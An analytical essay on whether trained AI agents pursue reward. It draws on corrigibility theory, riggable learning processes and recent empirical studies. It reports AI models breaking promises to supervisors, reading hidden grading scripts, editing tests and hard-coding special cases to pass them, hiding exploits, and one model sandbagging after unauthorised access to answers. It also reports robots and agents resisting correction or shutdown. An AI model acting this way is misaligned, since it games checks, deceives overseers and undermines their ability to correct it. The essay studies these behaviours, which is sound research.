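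Some errors in the prior can never be detected. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that receives a large reward because something in the world pleased people. The agent may conclude instead that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

On the three-lever machine, let D be the hypothesis that the true reward is whatever the display shows. D and the ordinary account predict the same displays before and after the agent presses the button, so the agent's probability $q$ for D never changes. Pressing the button is worth $3q + 1.2(1-q)$ and exploring is worth 2.5, so the agent presses if $q$ is above about 72%. An observer who sees the agent press the button cannot conclude that it wants the signal, because the agent may be trying to satisfy the true reward function and be wrong about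 what that function is.

Mistakes in the design matter most when people try to correct the agent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action regardless of what the human tells it or what it has learned about the human's preferences. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

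Adding an option to shut down does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down is worth less than carrying on. Hard-wiring the robot to obey a shutdown order restores a positive average of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the place where the order takes effect. Earlier proofs that such robots accept correction assume that the robot's beliefs are correct, as Carey notes.

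An agent with correct beliefs may also see little value in correction once it is confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example in which an assistant can book an expensive hotel for its user at once or propose it and let the user decide.

| How much the user would value the hotel (all values in the range equally likely) | Book at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 |
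| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 |

The third row extends Neth's example. Asking is always slightly better, but by the third row even a trivial delay would outweigh the gain. Neth adds that the assistant may mishear the answer. In the second row, if it mishears more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking.

The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that an agent may foresee a time when it has learned all it can from people and will do better without them, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off now. This would be harmless if its prior and likelihood were sure to lead it to the right reward function. If they lead it to the wrong one, it will resist correction much as an agent with a wrong fixed goal would.

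### Learning that the agent can steer

Even when the designer specifies exactly what counts as evidence, the agent may be able to choose what evidence it gets. Armstrong imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two moral views, one on which baking cakes is good and one on which causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it already knows that if it asks its programmers first, they will say "cake".

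If the agent asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a total of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep giving deaths half weight and cause three, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. A sound Bayesian reasoner would change its mind as soon as it knew what a reliable answer would be, but this agent's rule changes its values only when somebody gives the answer.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give precise conditions for avoiding such problems. They describe a learning process as a rule $\rho(R \mid h)$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history $h$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if each possible environment $\mu$ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, $\eta(R \mid \mu)$, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

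$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu \eta(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The weaker condition is that the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R \rho(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true.

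The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the standard for a good career. Success is worth 10 by the banker's standard and 1 by the doctor's, because banking is easier to do well in. The prior determines what kind of process this is.

| Prior over the parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
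|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. With all four pairs of answers equally likely, the child cannot predict which parent would recommend banking, so it cannot favour banking or medicine. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer. No fact about the environment could make the right career depend on which parent the child asks.

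Under the third prior, the child picks its reward function by picking a parent, so it asks its mother and gets 10 instead of 1. It would still ask her if doing so lowered its score by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is more than 1. Yet under either reward function, it would then have scored one point more by asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this.

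They also simulated the example on a grid with money at one end and a stethoscope at the other. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It asked neither and went straight to the money, because it gave each standard half weight as long as it had not asked. By its own calculation this was worth 4.9, but by the doctor's standard it scored −0.1.

Unriggable processes have problems too. In one chess example, a coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing. Losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap.

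Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child with four equally likely pairs, the counterpart uses odd mixtures of the two standards, such as one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. So an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour cannot tell whether its reward function was settled in advance.

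### When the task fixes the reward function

Because chance settles a meta-training task $M$ and its reward function $R_M$ before the first step, the learning process of an ideal Bayes-adaptive agent is uninfluenceable by construction. Let each task be an environment, and let $\eta$ give probability 1 to that task's own reward function. The definition then reduces to the ordinary posterior:

$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_{M:\,R_M = R} p(M \mid h) = p(R \mid h)$$

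The agent's expected posterior equals its prior $p(R)$ under any policy, as for every Bayesian agent. On the three-lever machine, exploring reveals which reward function holds and pressing the button doesn't, but the average probability of A is one half either way. The agent therefore cannot make A more likely by choosing what to observe.

This result fails when the agent's likelihood is wrong. Suppose pressing the button doesn't use up a pull, and the agent believes whatever the display shows after a later pull. It can press the button, pull left, see a 1 and become certain of A, even if B is true. The probability of A after this plan is always 1 instead of averaging one half, so the process is riggable. The agent expects a total of 3 from pulling left three times, but it earns 1.5 on average, less than the 1.8 it could get from the safe lever.

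The result also fails if the reward function depends on what happens during the task. Payoffs that change regardless of what the agent does, as in Wang and colleagues' restless bandits, cause no difficulty. But people who supervise an agent usually want to revise its reward function as it works, and Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which allows this is almost certainly riggable. If one of the levers swapped the payoffs, the designer would have to decide whether to label the swap a change in the machine's state under a fixed reward function or a change in the reward function itself, which is the same choice that the definition of tampering requires.

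Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their proposed repair with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its instructions. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. The repair is to use the reward that the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, which makes the process uninfluenceable again. But Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made that correction had the agent stayed off.

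### Four test situations

These differences suggest four tests on the three-lever machine. The agent knows how the counter behaves in every test. In all but the button test, it also starts out certain that A holds, so left is the good lever. The last column gives the most likely behaviour of a network that has learned only responses that worked in training, although no firm prediction follows from the summary reading.

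| Test | Signal reading | Latent-function reading | Summary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal hidden: two pulls remain, the counter is covered, and lifting the cover takes up one pull | Lifts the cover, to see one 1 instead of none | Pulls left twice, to earn 2 instead of 1 | Responds to a blank counter as it would to the most similar input in training |
| Signal falsified: crossed wires make the counter show 1 for right and 0 for left | Pulls right | Pulls left | Probably follows the counter, as in training |
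| Signal steerable: the button is available at even odds with three pulls left | Presses the button | Explores | Presses only if something similar brought reward in training |
| Signal in conflict with the task: the counter works as built but rewards right, and the designer says that left is the task | Pulls right | Pulls left if it trusts the designer over the counter about the true function | Follows whichever cue was more useful in training |

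The last test is the hardest to interpret, because "the true reward function" could mean either the rule built into the machine or the rule the designer intended. An agent that takes the built rule to be the true one will pull right for the sake of the function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues stipulate that the intended function is the true one.

It is also hard to ensure that a trained network knows how the counter behaves. Both kinds of agent will follow the counter if they don't know that the wires are crossed. A designer could teach the network about faults by including faulty counters in its training, but then the outer training algorithm has to score its behavior on those machines. Scoring by the displayed number would teach the network to press the button, and scoring by the true reward would teach it not to. Either way, training the network to recognize faults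 would also influence which number it pursues.

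## What experiments on trained agents show

The earliest relevant experiments used small networks whose counters always worked, so the signal and latent-function readings predicted the same pulls. They tested whether a trained network's memory holds anything like a belief, which all three readings require because they involve a posterior. Later experiments are closer to the four tests on the three-lever machine. Some separate the reward from a feature that usually accompanies it, and others change what a language model believes about the process that scores it.

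### A posterior in a small network's memory

Ortega and colleagues had argued from theory that a meta-trained network should do Bayesian updating internally. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using 14 tasks whose exact Bayesian solution they could compute. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it played a two-lever machine. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a random draw of the hidden quantities from a fixed prior.

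On the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the exact solution the same sequence and measured how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities were at each step. The lever machines needed a cruder comparison, because several policies can be optimal and two perfect agents may pull different levers. There they compared only the rewards:

$$d = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{\text{Bayes}} - r_t^{\text{network}}\right)\right|$$

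Here $K = 500$ is the number of test episodes and $T = 20$ is the number of steps in each. Over ten training runs per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solutions on both measures. Of the two results, the one for the lever machines is weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning, because cruder rules can earn nearly as much.

Mikulik and colleagues therefore also looked at the networks' memory. A network with frozen weights is a *state machine*, in which each input changes the memory's state and produces an output. The exact solution is a state machine too. On a lever machine with unrelated payout rates, its state is the number of successes and failures on each lever. One machine *simulates* another if each state of the second can be matched to a state of the first so that, given the same input, matched states produce the same output and lead to matched states.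 Mikulik and colleagues trained a small separate network to find the best matching in each direction, then measured the remaining errors.

The exact solution simulated the trained networks very well, but the reverse was not always true, probably because the networks store more information than they need. A Bayesian predictor is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, because nothing in its training pushes it to discard the order.

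On the lever machines, even untrained networks often matched the exact solution's states about as well as trained ones did. A large network with random weights tends to map every history to a different state, so a good enough translator can recover the counts from that state. Recovering a posterior from a network's memory is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the posterior. The outputs also match after translation, which is better evidence.

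Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges on it, and they warn that either condition may fail on harder tasks. Their comparisons also used the kinds of task the networks had trained on. In their illustrations, networks trained on 20-step episodes kept performing well for 30 steps, but that is a small departure from training.

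For small networks on simple tasks, "under a posterior" describes something in the agent's memory as well as its behaviour. When the counter is sound, this finding doesn't distinguish the signal reading from the latent-function reading. It doesn't rule out the summary reading either, because the belief may be only a tally.

### Mazes with the cheese moved

An agent's target is easier to see when a designer separates the reward from something that always accompanied it in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier case of a video game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than seek the coin.

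Langosco and colleagues reported this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), along with a similar result in mazes. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it headed for the corner instead of the cheese.

Going to an empty corner produces neither a high signal nor cheese, so the simplest versions of the signal and latent-function readings fail for this agent. But the agent had no reward input and its weights were frozen, so it could not discover its mistake. "Reward is for reaching the corner" and "reward is for reaching the cheese" fitted its training equally well. It may have learned the first as an estimate of the reward function, which would make it another case of what Leike calls inner misalignment.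 Or it may have learned a habit of going to the corner without estimating reward.

Researchers can test whether the agent goes to the corner out of habit or because it believes the corner is rewarded by changing its beliefs about reward. If the belief sends it there, a new belief that the cheese is rewarded should send it to the cheese. An agent acting out of habit would still go to the corner. Giving a maze-running network a new belief on demand is hard, but researchers can do something close to it with a language model.

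### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, study *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. By their definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and adapts its behaviour to whatever it thinks that grader will score highly. The grader may be the program that scores answers in training, the scorer of a later test, or a monitor watching the model at work. A model that earns high rewards out of habit, without representing the grader, does not count as reward-seeking.

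To change a model's beliefs, the researchers used *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training an already trained model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that all treat a false claim as true. One set described an OpenAI grader that gives better marks to Python code written with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, than to code with explicit for-loops. Each claim took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). None of the documents showed an AI model writing code in the favoured style, because the model might then have imitated that style without aiming for better marks.

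The researchers' first attempts, which used one belief at a time, failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader prefers may conclude that users prefer it too, and write comprehensions to help them. The researchers call this *belief transfer*.

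They therefore gave each model two beliefs that pull in opposite directions. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ a rival authority such as the users, $f$ a feature of the code and $\neg f$ its opposite. One copy of the model learns that $G$ prefers $f$ and $D$ prefers $\neg f$. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that have feature $f$, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

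If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero however often it wrote comprehensions, and a model that served users would have a negative gap.

A feature that appears in 98% of answers has little room to become more common, so a raw gap can understate a strong effect. For most comparisons the researchers use *log-odds* instead. If the feature appears at rate $R_1$ in the first copy's answers and $R_2$ in the second's, the gap becomes

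$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

An increase of one unit multiplies the odds of seeing the feature by about 2.7, whatever the starting rate.

The researchers used three choices of coding style that make no substantive difference: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping on them. They contrasted the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. They expected the law to matter least, which made it a useful control. Both sides of each contrast had the same number of documents, almost exactly the same number of tokens, and a similar tone. The researchers also ran contrasts without the grader, such as users against the leadership, to check whether a model was becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

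### Testing the measure on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is aiming at, so Højmark and colleagues first tested the measure on models they had trained to please one authority. They trained three, all from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing model, the comprehension gap against users was 81 points.

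The user-pleasing model was an exception on the three other sets of tasks, leaning slightly towards the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to its training, because it had absorbed its aim less firmly than the other models and the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Something in the grader documents may also make them more persuasive. This would distort a single model's gap, but it would matter less when comparing two versions of a model that had read the same documents. In that comparison, the measure moved towards users on all four sets of tasks, as it should have.

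A harder test used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The documents about graders never mentioned this method.

| Model | Grader gap before training to cheat | Grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
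| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three rivals. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly, which fits its larger change. A narrow habit of editing test files would not lead a model to write comprehensions for a grader that rewards them, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying whatever scores them.

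This is the study's closest result to a Bayes-adaptive agent on a new lever machine. The code style that the grader rewarded was new to the model, and copies of the model that had learned opposite things about the grader pursued opposite styles. But the model took in the evidence about reward through changes to its weights, whereas a true Bayes-adaptive agent would take it in through its memory.

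### The trend during an o3 training run

The researchers then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the o3 released to the public. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

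The gaps in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between other authorities changed much less.

| Pair of authorities | Probability that the average gap grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
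| Users and European law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and European law | 0.835 |

These probabilities account for chance variation among one trained model's answers, but not for variation between repeated training runs. The researchers trained most settings only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates of comprehensions all fell between 82% and 86%. This is reassuring, although any two of the runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

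The rise was also uneven. It was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank, with a 17% chance that it had grown. All the evidence of a trend comes from one training run.

Højmark and colleagues consider several other explanations for the trend. Later checkpoints reason at greater length, but the trend also appears among answers of similar length. It does not depend on the log-odds scale, because raw percentages rise too. The most serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents better. In one comparison of long answers, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from roughly 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the researchers included only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. However, on the ten sets of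 tasks added for this part of the study, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers.

An answer passed this check if the model recalled either authority's preference correctly, and the models almost always recalled only the grader's. A model that does this isn't choosing between the two preferences. It may even assume that users agree with the grader, which is the belief transfer the design was supposed to exclude. The rising gap is good evidence that beliefs about the grader had more influence on later checkpoints, but it is less clear that those checkpoints knowingly overrode users more often.

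The researchers also tried the easier method of stating the two preferences in the prompt. Both the early and late checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late checkpoint's gaps were no larger, and often smaller. The researchers think this method fails because capable models recognise the stated conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes submitted code in the users' style after reasoning that the contrast was a test. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following prompt instructions, which would shrink its gaps.

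These are plausible reasons for distrusting the prompts. The researchers also argue that the prompts fail to reproduce the expected trend, but this argument is weaker because the trend is itself in question. They also revised the documents and training recipe extensively before the document method gave reliable results. They acknowledge that if they found no gap in a new model using this method, they could not tell whether the model lacked the tendency or the recipe had failed.

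### Promises to a supervisor

The study's honesty tests involve a more important conflict than one over quotation marks. In one test, the model needs an editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get the necessary permission it must promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned, from documents, that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The last column below converts the published percentages into odds.

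| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 times |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 times |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion barely changed its behaviour, while those describing a grader that rewards honesty made it mostly honest. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent in the model's reasoning.

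The late checkpoint also had the larger gap on a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator.

One published transcript from the promise test shows the model choosing between two known preferences, which the short coding tasks rarely do. Its reasoning first covers the leadership's view that a broken commitment is a failure even if the task gets done, and then how a grader would mark the unfinished code. The model then makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it does not indicate how often the model reasons this way.

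On the three-lever machine, the equivalent is the test in which the counter and the designer indicate different tasks. The late checkpoint behaves like an agent that follows the counter. This fits the signal reading, and it also fits the latent-function reading if the agent trusts the counter over the designer. The study is evidence against the view that the model mainly aims at what its designers intend.

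The model also received no score during these tests. It acted on what it believed a grader would reward. On the signal reading, it has a reason to do that only if it expects a grader to score it, as it does in the transcript. The test therefore differs from a covered counter, where the agent knows it will receive no number.

The result is harder to reconcile with some versions of the summary reading. Two copies of the late checkpoint started with identical weights, read documents about the same topics with the preferences reversed, and then behaved very differently. If the documents worked as intended, the model's beliefs about reward caused the difference, so a list of fixed habits won't describe the model, but a summary that includes those beliefs still could. Training might have left a general response, "do what scores well", without giving the model anything it wants for its own sake.

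Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers two motives that the tests cannot separate. A model may value the grader's approval as an end in itself, or it may seek approval to protect something else, for example because it expects training to change a model that scores badly. Both would count as reward-seeking as long as the model thinks a grader is watching.

### Looking for the grader inside the model

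A model can take its grader into account without mentioning it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched for this in its models' *activations*, the internal numbers a network computes as it works. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions, which sometimes contain made-up details.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports an analysis of tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic decoded the model's activations into descriptions at 50 random points in each episode, then had another Claude model judge whether any description referred to a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the judge found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned grading. In 0.5% of episodes, it also found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour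 to exploit the grader, though some of those prompts did mention grading. Anthropic calls the findings preliminary and does not trust the method to give exact rates. Sampling so few points could have missed many cases.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reported that grader awareness was most common in coding environments that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit, and that it increased there during training. Most of it was passive, amounting to a belief that something would grade the work. Because the decoding tool can produce made-up content, the researchers checked it with a second method, which compared the model's activations with those produced by short phrases about graded and ungraded coding. The two methods gave broadly similar results. The researchers studied a different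 version of the model from the two the card covers, so the findings may not carry over exactly.

Anthropic then tested whether the model's awareness of being trained and graded affected its behaviour. They found the direction in the activations that separates "writing code" from "writing code in training and being graded", and pushed the model away from the graded end while it worked, a technique called *steering*. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its score for behaviour also fell. The substance of its code seemed largely unaffected, although Anthropic did not measure this.

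Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model. We would expect this under the signal reading, because the model has no reason to try to impress a grader when none is present. But a model could show the same pattern if it had learned certain behaviors in training environments and repeated them whenever a task looked similar.

Another experiment at least partly supports this second explanation. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. The habits therefore also depend on other features of the prompt. Steering shows that a representation of being graded has some effect on behaviour, but that representation concerns whether someone is grading, while the contrastive study changed beliefs about what the grader rewards. Neither Anthropic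 result establishes why the model responds to the grader.

### Reading the answers and changing the test

Tampering with the reward seems to be stronger evidence for the signal reading. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that were easy to cheat at, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Their training had encouraged cheating, but it had not included rewriting the reward code.

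Cases have become more frequent, but many involve hidden grading material rather than the reward itself. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that both early and late o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grading material, in up to a third of samples. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent tester of AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test set. METR detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

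A grading script is evidence about what is rewarded, so even an agent that wants to satisfy the true reward function has a reason to read it, if it takes the script to express that function. Reading the script therefore differs from pressing the button on the three-lever machine. What the agent does after reading the script is more informative. One o3 checkpoint found a hidden script that checked the code for a certain pattern, and inserted the pattern although it had nothing to do with the task. An agent that took the user's request as the true objective would have left the pattern out.

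Editing the tests is closer to changing the counter. After Redwood's two cheating models had read the documents about graders, Højmark and colleagues gave them programming problems with an extra test that contradicted one of the others, so no honest solution could pass.

| Model | Edited the test file | Passed the impossible test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 2% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | 2% | 39% |
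| Kimi K2.5, original | 0% | Lower than the version trained to cheat |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | 13% | Higher than the original |

The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b seldom edited the test file. More often, it wrote a special case into its solution that returned the contradictory answer when the impossible test required it. A special case exploits what the tests measure without changing them, while an edit changes the standard that the model's work must meet. Redwood's training had rewarded solutions that passed, even when they passed because a model had changed the tests. The edits are therefore what one would expect from scoring an agent by its test results, and they give little information about whether a model without such training would tamper.

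An agent may also choose to score lower than it could. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. The reason it gave was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that wanted only the highest score on that test would have submitted the perfect answer. The model may have been trying to protect its later scores, keep people's approval or avoid being corrected, and its behaviour on this one test fits all three aims.

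## Whether to call the result a terminal goal

The phrase "wants whatever this environment rewards" can describe two kinds of want, and an agent could have one without the other. A judge therefore has to separate them before asking whether either is a terminal goal.

### Two ways to want what the machine rewards

Philosophers mark the difference with the terms *de dicto* and *de re*, Latin for "about what is said" and "about the thing". Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains them with the sentence "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat). On the de dicto reading, the speaker wants to own some sloop or other, while on the de re reading, there is a particular sloop the speaker wants. Only the de dicto want involves the concept of a sloop, since someone who has never heard of sloops can still want the one at the end of the pier.

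Suppose the three-lever agent has learned that function A holds, so the left lever gives reward. On the de re reading, the agent wants to pull the left lever, which happens to be the one that gives reward. On the de dicto reading, it wants to pull whichever lever gives reward, and it pulls the left one because it believes that lever does.

Michael Smith used the distinction in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to ask why good people's motives follow their moral judgements. In one of his examples, a lifelong libertarian voter becomes convinced that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and the voter's motives change with the judgement. A desire to vote libertarian cannot explain the change. A standing de dicto desire to do whatever is right can, but Smith thinks this explanation misdescribes good people. A man who wants to save his wife rather than a stranger only because it is right treats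 her as incidental, and Smith calls his attitude a moral fetish. Smith argues instead that judging an act to be right directly produces a new desire to do it, unless the person is irrational.

The agent with a prior of 0.8 on A is in the voter's position when B is true. It pulls the left lever, gets a reward of 0 and switches to the right one. A standing want for whatever the machine rewards would explain the switch. So would an account like Smith's, in which the belief that the right lever gives reward produces a new want to pull it, without any underlying want for reward. Training could have built this link between belief and want into the weights. The switch therefore rules out a fixed want to pull left, but it doesn't establish that the agent wants reward itself.

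The two explanations make different predictions if the agent can affect what the machine rewards. Suppose it knows that A holds and has two pulls left, and an engineer offers to rewire the machine so that pulling right gives a reward of 2 and pulling left gives nothing. An agent that wants whatever the machine rewards at the time accepts, because it will get 4 instead of 2. An agent that has newly come to want left pulls for their own sake refuses, because it can foresee that it would pull right after the rewiring. A third agent, which wants to satisfy whichever rule the machine had at the start, has no reason to accept, because it would pull left either way. The phrase "whatever the machine rewards" could describe the first agent or the third, and the difference between them matters a great deal if the agent can influence its own instructions.

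*Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* describes a reading between the two, which Janet Fodor identified in 1979. Jules tries a Big Kahuna burger and now craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce, a combination only Big Kahuna burgers have. He has no particular burger in mind and doesn't think of what he craves as a Big Kahuna burger, yet it seems true that he wants one. Similarly, a network could want rewarded levers by wanting levers with some feature the rewarded ones share, without representing anything as rewarded. For a small network, this is easier to believe than the de dicto want.

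However, the paper assumes that the feature attracting Jules must be the one that makes the burger a Big Kahuna. On the latent-function reading, the machine's rule determines whether a pull is rewarded. If 1s on the counter attract the network, it is responding to a sign of reward, so "wants what is rewarded" describes it only while the counter works.

Smith's fetishism charge concerns the character of good people, so it is no evidence that de dicto wants are rare. Lillehammer rejects the charge, and Bosco (2025) also challenges it. In one of Lillehammer's cases, a woman who is temporarily indifferent to her husband's feelings avoids an affair only because she wants to do what is right, so that want acts as a safeguard. Designers have a similar reason to prefer a de dicto want in a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot brings coffee without wanting coffee, so it can stop when the person's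 tastes change.

### Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the *reward hypothesis* among the dogmas of reinforcement learning. It holds that all goals can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Even if it is true, it only concerns which goals designers can express as rewards, and a network trained on a reward might still pursue something else.

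The writer Gwern Branwen argues that some networks do come to pursue reward, citing the swapped levers as an example. The algorithm that trains the recurrent network has no model of the environment and makes no plans, but according to Branwen, the network it produces has a model and uses it to get reward. Evolution cannot plan either, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. So a network may optimise reward even if its training algorithm doesn't.

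Branwen treats the network's quick switch as a sign that it plans with a model. Another of Branwen's examples suggests a more demanding test. A person who hears that the cheese has moved walks straight to the new place, while a mouse has to find the old place empty a few times before it changes course. The lever network is more like the mouse, since it switches only after failed pulls. The models that Højmark and colleagues studied are closer to the person, because documents about a grader changed their coding style before any grader had rewarded the new style.

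Branwen also describes the reverse process. Once a planner has solved the swapping-levers problem, a designer could replace it with a one-line rule that changes levers when the sum of past rewards is too low, saving millions of calculations per pull. An observer who sees only the pulls may not be able to tell whether the planner is still there.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner set out the opposing view for methods that adjust a network directly towards actions that earned reward, without building a model of the world. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that earns reward for binning rubbish was probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its responses to those. If it later discovers that pressing a button delivers reward, it can foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish.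 It does not press the button, because that outcome is bad by the concerns it already has.

Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in every maze is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that care above all about genetic fitness.

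To make the claim testable, Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Turner's illustration is eating pizza. A reward optimiser would take the reward with no pizza over pizza with no reward. (Turner suspects that most people would take the pleasure without the pizza unless they were very hungry, and grants that pleasure is one of the weaker human motives.)

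Turner's robot handles rubbish throughout training, so it can develop a concern for rubbish. Wang and colleagues' meta-trained network had no such history with the photographs it was tested on. Instead, the reward input and the benefit of following it recurred from task to task. Turner accepts that training on many kinds of task may strengthen reward-based processing in all of them, while strengthening each task-specific response only in its own narrow setting. Branwen's example is therefore close to the case where Turner's argument is weakest.

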